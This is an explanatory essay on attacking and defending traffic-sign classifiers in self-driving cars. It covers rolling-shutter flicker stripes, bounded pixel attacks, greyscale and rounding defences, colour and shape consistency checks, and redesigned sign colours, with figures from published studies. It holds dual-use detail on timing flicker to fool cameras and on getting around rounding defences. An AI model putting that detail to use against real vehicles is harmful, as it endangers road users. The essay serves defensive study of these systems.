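Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the sensor's rows one after another, usually from top to bottom. If the light changes in the meantime, different rows record different colours.

Suppose a lamp switches between red and green every millisecond. It completes 500 cycles a second, far above the 50 to 90 a second that the eye can follow, so a driver sees steady yellowish light. A sensor that starts a new row every 30 microseconds starts about 33 rows before the lamp changes colour, so the picture has alternating red and green bands of that height. With the camera and lens in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, a sign 60 centimetres high at 20 metres covers about 120 rows, enough for three or four bands.

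The exposure time determines how distinct the bands are. If each row collects light for 0.5 milliseconds, half of the rows record only one of the lamp's colours. At 1.5 milliseconds, every row records a mixture that is between one third and two thirds red. At 2 milliseconds, every row collects equal amounts of both colours, so the bands disappear.

The sign's paint limits the colours the stripes can take, just as it limits the colours a projector can produce on the sign. On a stop sign, the stripes would differ mainly in hue on the white letters and mainly in brightness on the red background.

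GhostStripe, the attack in the 2024 paper, adjusts the flicker as the car moves so that the stripes stay in place on the sign. The researchers drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days and ran the images through a GTSRB classifier. With white-box access to the classifier, the basic version made it misread an average of 81.5 per cent of frames. A second version, which needs a sensor attached to the victim's car, made the classifier report "priority road" in 83.2 per cent of frames.

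Random coloured stripes almost never caused an error, so the pattern had to suit the classifier. Incidental flicker from street lamps or shop signs may therefore be fairly harmless to a classifier like this one. The researchers did not test grey stripes of the same brightness, so it is unclear whether the pattern needed colour.

The sign's outline also seems to matter. In tests with a stationary camera, the basic version worked on 92 per cent of frames of a 30 km/h sign but only 55 per cent of frames of a yield sign. With black-box access, it never worked on the yield sign. The researchers attribute this to the yield sign's unusual downward-pointing triangle.

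As the exposure calculation suggests, the attack depended on a fast shutter. At 1/750 of a second or less, it worked at every distance in a scale model of the road. At 1/500 of a second it worked only at close range, and at 1/250 of a second it never produced the classification the attacker wanted. A longer exposure would therefore be a simple defence, but it blurs the picture, because a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 6 centimetres in 1/250 of a second.

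A sensor with a global shutter would remove the stripes because it exposes all rows at the same time, giving each frame one uniform tint. The tint could still vary from frame to frame, but it would not create false edges across the sign. GhostStripe also suggests reading the rows in random order, and notes that either change would add costs for manufacturers.

Reading the rows in random order would break each 33-row band into single lines scattered over the picture. Averaging nine neighbouring rows would then cut the colour variation to about a third, but would hardly change a solid band. The researchers did not test this defence, and it would make the edges of a nearby sign look ragged when the car is moving. The sensor takes about 33 milliseconds to read all its rows, so two neighbouring rows could be read almost that far apart in time, and at 50 km/h the car moves about 45 centimetres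 in that interval.

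## Does less colour, or better use of colour, make recognition harder to fool?

Removing colour does not protect a recogniser against the standard bounded attack, because the attacker can use the whole permitted change to alter brightness. Greyscale conversion removes only changes that do not affect brightness, and it can make two sign colours harder to tell apart. Defences that keep colour have done better in tests, either by checking it against a sign's shape and symbol or by giving the symbols new colours. However, most of those tests either used attacks that did not target the whole defence or used computer-generated images of a few signs.

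### What greyscale conversion removes

Suppose an attacker may change each of a pixel's red, green and blue values by at most $\varepsilon$. Luminance then changes by

$$\Delta Y=0.299\,\delta_R+0.587\,\delta_G+0.114\,\delta_B,\qquad |\Delta Y|\le(0.299+0.587+0.114)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon.$$

The weights add up to 1, so a change of 8 levels in all three channels also changes luminance by 8 levels. An attacker who edits the colour image can therefore do as much to a greyscale network as one who edits the grey image directly within the same bound, except at pixels with a channel already near 0 or 255. In a yellow pixel (255, 200, 0), for example, red is already at its maximum, so the attacker can raise luminance by only 5.6 levels.

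Converting an image to greyscale removes colour changes that cancel out in the weighted sum used to calculate luminance. For example, adding 8 levels of red and subtracting 4 of green changes luminance by less than 0.1, which disappears when the software rounds to whole levels. In an infrared attack, conversion would remove the false tint but leave the added brightness, whereas an infrared cutoff filter blocks both.

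This partial cancelling can make a greyscale network look safer than it is. Bounded attacks usually change each value by the maximum allowed, up or down. If the directions in the three channels were independent, luminance would change by 8 levels when all three agreed, by 1.4 when green opposed the other two, and by 4.7 on average. A test that reused attacks designed for a colour network would therefore weaken them by about 40 per cent before they reached the greyscale one, whereas attacks designed for the greyscale network could still change luminance by the full 8 levels.

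Converting to greyscale also moves colours closer together. Luminance is a weighted average of the three channels, so two colours can never differ more in luminance than in their most different channel. The table shows how much of this difference is lost for the sign colours used earlier.

| Pair of colours | Largest difference in one channel | Difference in luminance |
|---|---|---|
| Red and white | 210 | 158 |
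| Red and blue | 200 | 9 |
| Yellow and orange | 70 | 41 |

An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels can close a gap of up to 16 between two colours by moving them towards each other. In greyscale, that is enough to erase the red diagonal from the blue background of a no-parking sign. In colour, the same attack would leave a gap of at least 184 levels.

A colour network could learn to compute luminance and ignore everything else, so the best possible colour network is at least as robust as the best possible greyscale one. But real networks are not the best possible, and removing colour could still help one that has learned to rely on a misleading colour cue.

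Experiments show that networks can still be fooled when images have no colour. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, report results on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 99.17 per cent of the digits correctly without an attack, but none correctly under attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255, which is far more than the usual bound for signs. On actual signs, the greyscale network of Hosseini and colleagues failed on negative images about as badly as their colour network. Neither experiment compares matched colour and greyscale networks under fresh bounded attacks, so the size of the difference on signs is unknown.

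### Fewer levels per channel

A milder way to simplify colour is to keep all three channels but round each value to one of a few levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) used this as part of a defence called feature squeezing. Their software runs the network on the original image and a simplified copy, and treats a large difference between the outputs as a sign of an attack.

Rounding removes most small changes but enlarges the rest. With 8 levels per channel, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. A value in the middle of its interval can move by 8 without any effect, while a value just below a rounding boundary jumps by 36. If the values are evenly spread, an attacker who pushes them all up by 8 moves about 22 per cent of them across a boundary. The average change is still 8, so rounding concentrates the attack on fewer pixels without weakening it overall.

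Rounding pixel values works much better when few of them lie near a boundary. About 82 per cent of MNIST pixels are almost black and 8 per cent almost white. When Eykholt and colleagues rounded every pixel to pure black or white, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 74.64 per cent without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gave 89.72 per cent, and the two together gave about 91 per cent. The combination helped more when the attacker exceeded the bound used in training. When each pixel could change by up to 0.35, it scored 87.13 per cent, against 34.88 for adversarial training alone. An attacker allowed changes of 0.5 could push any pixel across the threshold.

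Photographs of signs are much less suited to this treatment. In the dim light of the earlier projector example, white paint has a luminance of 120 and red paint 41. A threshold at 128 would turn both black, so the sign would no longer be visible.

Rounding also hides the direction in which an attacker should change a pixel, because a tiny change usually has no effect on the output. This stops a simple gradient attack but not one designed to get around rounding. An attacker can treat the rounding step as a smooth function while computing the direction, then test the result on the real system. Eykholt and colleagues used this technique against their adversarially trained network with rounding. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues had already defeated an early version of feature squeezing. They found images with only slight distortion that fooled the network and also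 passed the comparison.

### Outlines against shadows

A threshold that followed the local lighting would preserve the dim sign. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) used such a threshold in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* to defend against the shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues. Their software compares each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block centred on it, and makes the pixel white if it is brighter than that average and black otherwise. If a shadow halves every value in the block, it halves the average too, so the result does not change. Only pixels along the edge of the shadow, where the block is partly lit, can change.

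The network receives this black-and-white map as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. A second version of the defence replaces this map with an edge map, which marks where brightness changes sharply. The edge detector sets its thresholds from the median of the whole image. A deep shadow weakens the edges inside it but may hardly affect that median, so part of a symbol's outline can disappear from the edge map.

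Wang and colleagues trained the four-channel networks on shadowed and unshadowed signs and then reran the attacker's search against them. The table gives robust accuracy on GTSRB. The first two columns of results are for networks without the extra channel.

| Share of lightness left in the shadow | No defence | Training on shadows | Threshold map added | Edge map added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.63 | 15.89 | 73.82 | 75.41 |
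| 0.43 | 9.53 | 28.38 | 76.63 | 78.02 |
| 0.70 | 33.27 | 55.30 | 78.57 | 85.46 |

With the edge map, accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 98 per cent. As expected, the edge map was more sensitive to the depth of the shadow, but it still did better than the threshold map at every depth. It also made the attacker's search longer. At a lightness of 0.43, the search took an average of 456 queries with the edge map, compared with 126 when the only defence was training on shadows.

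Part of the gain may come from the training images, which included sheared, rotated and shifted copies. Both kinds of map, like rounding, hide gradients from an attacker, but that doesn't explain these results because the shadow attack uses only the network's scores. A search that relies on scores could still struggle with a map that changes in jumps, and a better search might fool the network more often. Even in these tests, shadows of average depth fooled the network that used the edge map on more than a fifth of the images. Wang and colleagues consider this robustness insufficient for sign recognition and call their method a starting point.

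An outline defence suits shadows better than stickers, because a sticker's edge is as sharp as a digit's. An edge map alone would also lose contrast polarity, since a black 50 on white and a white 50 on blue have the same outline. The four-channel design avoids this by keeping the original colours.

An attacker must not be able to edit the edge map separately from the picture. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes tests on GTSRB in which the software detects the edges again in the attacked image, so the attacker has to change the picture in a way that also produces the wrong edges.

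### Training with random colour changes

Showing a network the same objects in many colours makes it rely less on any one colour. In the experiment by Hosseini and Poovendran, such training restored most of the accuracy lost to a hue and saturation attack. However, the images were of animals and vehicles, for which any hue is acceptable. For traffic signs, the random colour changes must be limited so that they don't turn one sign into another.

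That limit is narrow for the American diamonds. The yellow in the earlier examples has a hue of 47 degrees and the orange 31. If training rotates each by up to 8 degrees either way, the two ranges meet at 39 degrees. With a wider range, the network would receive the same hue under two different labels and would learn to ignore the difference. The earlier white balance error shifts yellow by 12 degrees, so a safe range of rotations does not cover a plausible camera fault.

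Changing the gains of the three colour channels would imitate such faults better than rotating the hue. It also tints the sign's surroundings, which gives the network a clue to the colour of the light. A designer could use a wide range of random changes for signs that no other sign resembles, such as the stop sign, and a narrow range for diamond-shaped signs. None of the studies covered here has tested this on signs.

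Even if colour training taught a network to ignore hue and saturation completely, an attacker could still change luminance by the full amount the perturbation bound allows, just as with a greyscale network.

### Checking the colour of a sign against its name

Colour can also be used to check the classifier. If the classifier reports a blue sign but most of the sign is red, something has gone wrong. Eykholt and colleagues built such a check without a neural network. It picks out the pixels that probably belong to the sign, assigns each to red, yellow or blue according to its hue, and takes a weighted vote. The system accepts the classifier's answer only if that type of sign can have the winning colour.

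They tested the check on 3,021 images of stop signs. They used a targeted attack with a bound of 8 levels to try to make the classifier label each image as each of eight types of blue German sign and as a group of yellow American signs. The attack succeeded 13,633 times with a blue target and 2,389 times with a yellow one. The colour check still returned red in 93.53 and 95.33 per cent of these cases, respectively, so the system would have rejected the false label.

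The attack targeted only the classifier. When the team shifted the colour channels directly by 8 levels in various combinations, the check still returned red on only about 75 per cent of the images, and the others were mostly dark or blurred. Lowering red by 8 and raising blue by 8 changes a dark red pixel of (20, 5, 10) to (12, 5, 18), whose hue is closer to blue than to red. The same change turns the hue of the fresh red border by only about 3 degrees. A colour check is therefore weakest at night, when several of the attacks with light work best.

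The check also has a gap for white signs. White has no hue, so Eykholt and colleagues allowed white signs under all three colours. The check would therefore miss a stop sign misclassified as an American speed limit sign, which is white. Black and white stickers caused this error in 2017. The check would also miss a stop sign misclassified as a "do not enter" sign, since both are red.

Rejecting a wrong answer does not recover the right one. If the car discards "keep left" and reports nothing, it still misses the stop sign. The system could fall back on the colour group, which for red contains only "stop" and "do not enter", apart from the white signs. Otherwise it needs another source of information, such as a map or a human driver.

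### Combining many weak checks

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) went further and let the checks together override the classifier. Their system recognises 12 types of German sign and has 19 parts. The main part is GTSRB-CNN, the small network that earlier sticker attacks fooled. Fourteen other networks examine the border, three detect an arrow or an empty circle, and one reads digits.

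Conventional image processing prepares the input for these checks. An algorithm called GrabCut separates the sign from its background, and the border networks then receive only the border pixels, in colour. The software reduces the symbol to outlines. The checks therefore use colour only in the border, together with the border's shape.

Each check supports either a sufficient rule, such as "if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign", or a necessary rule, such as "if the sign is a stop sign, the border is an octagon". Every sign type has one rule of each kind. Six of the 12 types have a border that no other type shares, so the border alone can identify them. The other six, such as speed limits, need a sufficient rule about the symbol.

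For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the system scores each possible answer $o$ by

$$P(o)\propto\exp\Big(b_o+w_*\mathbf 1\{o=s_*\}+\sum_i w_i\mathbf 1\{s_i\Rightarrow o\}+\sum_j w_j\mathbf 1\{o\Rightarrow s_j\}\Big).$$

Here $s_*$ is the classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the results of the checks for sufficient and necessary rules, the $w$ are weights and $b_o$ is a constant. Each indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Suppose the classifier has a weight of 1 and outputs "no", while a border check for a sufficient rule has a weight of 2 and detects an octagon, and the constants are zero. "Stop sign" then scores 2 and "not a stop sign" scores 1. The probability of a stop sign is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73 per cent, so the combined answer is "stop sign" despite the classifier's output. If the border check for the necessary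 rule also detects an octagon, both answers satisfy that rule and their probabilities don't change. The necessary rule affects the result only when its check finds no octagon, which makes "stop sign" less likely.

The system learns the weights from examples. Since the classifier was almost always right on ordinary images, normal training would have given it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier's answer with a random wrong one in a fixed share of the training examples, which forced the system to give weight to the checks.

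The table compares an ordinary classifier with one that had adversarial training at a bound of 8 levels, each with and without the checks.

| Per cent correct | Ordinary, alone | Ordinary, with checks | Adversarially trained, alone | Adversarially trained, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.38 | 98.28 | 93.72 | 96.79 |
| Bounded attack, 8 levels | 43.13 | 71.76 | 71.76 | 81.58 |
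| Bounded attack, 32 levels | 3.63 | 26.13 | 13.01 | 30.61 |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 90 |
| Low contrast | 57.61 | 72.43 | 31.97 | 66.69 |

At 8 levels, adding the checks to the ordinary classifier was exactly as effective as adversarial training and reduced accuracy on unaltered images much less. Adversarial training also made the classifier far worse at reading low-contrast images, but the classifier with the checks read them better than the ordinary classifier alone. The sticker result of 87.5 per cent is large, but it represents 35 of only 40 images, and the team added the stickers digitally rather than printing them.

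These figures probably overstate the system's robustness. In what the paper calls the white-box setting, the attacker had access only to the main classifier and did not target the checks, most of which do not use the same inputs as the classifier. The team also trained a substitute network on the whole system's outputs and attacked that. The resulting images left the system with 76.18 per cent at 8 levels, but attacks through a substitute are usually weaker than direct ones. An attacker could instead approximate GrabCut and the edge detector with smooth functions, as attackers have done with rounding, and attack all 19 parts together.

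Gürel and colleagues tried several shares of false classifier answers in training and reported the best one for each kind of attack: 0.8 for bounded attacks, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for low contrast. A car's operator does not know in advance which attack to expect, but with a fixed share of 0.5, the checks still clearly improved on the classifier alone.

The border checks use colour and shape together, so the experiment doesn't show how much colour contributed. Running the checks on grey pixels as well would have measured this.

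### When the checks share a network

The case for many weak checks depends on their making different mistakes. In a simplified version of their system, Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least

$$1-e^{-2nd^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of checks of each kind and $d$ is the gap between the rates at which a check correctly and wrongly supports an answer. With a gap of 0.5, five checks of each kind guarantee about 92 per cent and ten guarantee over 99 per cent. The proof assumes that, once the true sign and the presence or absence of an attack are fixed, an error in one check makes an error in another no more likely.

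A single network with separate outputs for colour, shape and symbol violates the assumption that errors are independent. When Yu and colleagues attacked the colour output of such a network, the shape output failed almost as often. Suppose an attack fools each of the three outputs 30 per cent of the time. It would fool all three together 2.7 per cent of the time if the errors were independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always occurred together, in which case the second and third outputs would add no protection.

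An attack that makes all the outputs wrong at once defeats a consistency check only if the wrong answers fit each other. A blue triangle with the word "stop", for example, would still raise an alarm. But an attacker who knows the rules can aim for a consistent set, such as "white, rectangle, 45", and a shared network lets one pattern of changes push all the outputs towards it.

Separate networks make this harder but do not guarantee independence, because they start from the same image and often learn from the same examples. In the 2021 system, 17 of the 18 checks also had the same network design as the main classifier. Their different inputs probably mattered more than their separate training. In the attacked images that Gürel and colleagues show, GrabCut and the edge detector still extracted the border and symbol correctly. Bleached paint or coloured light would be a harder test, because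 either changes the border colour itself.

### Giving the symbols new colours

The signs themselves could also change. In *Adversarial Robustness through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) optimised the colour and drawing of each sign's symbol together with the network. They worked with seven European signs, three prohibitions and four warnings. The borders and outlines stayed the same, so the network still had a red-edged circle or triangle to recognise.

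For each sign, they first collected five alternative symbols from the internet, such as other silhouettes of a bicycle. They trained five networks on each alternative and kept the symbol with the highest average robust accuracy.

Then they optimised the colours. The aim, in symbols, is

$$\min_{\theta,\,c}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f_\theta(x_c+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ for the symbol colours, $x_c$ for an image of a sign in those colours and $\delta$ for the attack. The software trained the network for a fraction of a pass through the data, with attacked images, and then moved the symbol colours a small step in the direction that reduced the error. It repeated this 600 times for bounded attacks and 400 times for stickers. This required a way of computing how each symbol colour affects the finished picture. The team therefore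 rebuilt the image generator of Maletzky and colleagues so that gradients could pass through its blur, noise and darkening effects. The generator produced 22,050 images from 14 scenes, and the team kept four of the scenes for testing.

The final tests used two kinds of attack. One was AutoAttack, a standard set of four bounded attacks, with a limit of 8 levels. The other placed four stickers of any colour where they did the most damage, covering about 5 per cent of the image. All the networks in the table had adversarial training, so the gains are on top of that defence.

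| Network and attack | Unattacked, old signs | Unattacked, new signs | Attacked, old signs | Attacked, new signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, bounded | 87.84 | 93.47 | 49.25 | 74.43 |
| MobileNet, bounded | 77.29 | 89.33 | 28.09 | 60.58 |
| VGG, bounded | 87.98 | 93.34 | 48.55 | 73.88 |
| ResNet, stickers | 95.81 | 97.11 | 67.53 | 83.86 |
| MobileNet, stickers | 92.50 | 95.58 | 45.28 | 69.86 |

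Most defences lose some ordinary accuracy in gaining robustness, but the new signs improved both. The gain did not depend on optimising the network and the signs together. Networks trained from scratch on the finished designs came within about 3 points of the jointly optimised ones under bounded attacks, and within 1.66 points under stickers when all seven signs were new. The new signs also improved results with a different method of adversarial training, from 52.67 to 69.26 per cent. The team tried to confirm the bounded results with a verification tool, which found no further successful attacks but could not prove any image safe.

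Colour contributed more than the choice of symbol. The optimised colours lay near the corners of the RGB range, where each channel is 0 or 255, with white left out. This fits the earlier calculation. Two black symbols differ only in their outlines, which may be a few pixels wide in a small image. But if the symbols have different corner colours, at least one channel differs by 255 levels over their whole area, and an attack of 8 levels barely changes that difference.

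Bright colours alone were not enough. When the team assigned the seven corner colours to the seven signs at random, robust accuracy was lower than with new symbols in the old colours. Colours drawn at random from the whole range also did worse. Which sign gets which colour evidently matters, perhaps because signs with similar symbols need the most different colours.

People could still read the new signs. The team had online participants study a legend, then showed each of them 14 images and asked them to choose each sign's meaning from seven options. Among the 108 participants whose answers the team analysed, those shown standard signs got 94 per cent right. Those shown signs designed to resist bounded attacks got 90 per cent, a small but statistically significant drop. Those shown signs designed to resist stickers got 93 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the result for standard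 signs. But the participants had just learned the new colours from the legend, and they were not driving. A driver who unexpectedly saw a magenta bicycle on a sign might hesitate over whether the colour meant something.

### Would redesigned signs work on the road?

The method may lose much of its benefit with more signs. Apart from white, there are only seven corner colours, enough for seven signs to have one each. GTSRB has 43 sign types, so at least one colour would have to cover seven or more of them, and the network would again have to separate those by symbol and border.

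The use of computer-generated images is another limit. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images scored 93.31 per cent on similar images but 79.49 per cent on real GTSRB photographs of the same seven signs. Shua and colleagues could not photograph the new signs, because none exist on the road, and they applied all the stickers digitally. They also produced one set of designs to resist bounded attacks and another to resist stickers. A road authority can put up only one set, and they leave a design that resists both for future work.

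In *RED*, Yang (2024) also used machine learning to redesign road signs so that they would resist many kinds of patch, without assuming a particular attacker. The redesign markedly reduced vulnerability to patches in both digital and physical tests.

New symbol colours would also make recognisers depend more on colour, and Shua and colleagues did not test that dependence. Neither an attack of 8 levels nor stickers on a twentieth of the image can recolour a symbol, but coloured light, a tinted film or a wrong white balance can change its colour completely. If two signs with similar symbols differ mainly in colour, such a change could make one look like the other.

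Greyscale recognisers and cameras with mostly clear filters would gain less from the redesign. Pure yellow is only 29 luminance levels darker than pure white, so a yellow symbol on a white background would nearly disappear in greyscale and be hard for people to read at a distance. Shua and colleagues suggest adding constraints for colour-blind drivers. A minimum luminance contrast would help those drivers and greyscale cameras, though it would rule out some of the brightest colours.

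The largest obstacle is practical, because a country would have to replace every sign of the affected types and amend its colour rules, and drivers would have to learn the new designs. Recognisers would need to read both old and new signs during the change, which could last many years. The old signs would remain as easy to attack as before, so the full benefit would come only once they had all been replaced. Shua and colleagues accept that their method is not ready for use on roads, and suggest that licence plates might be a better place to start because they face fewer economic and policy constraints.
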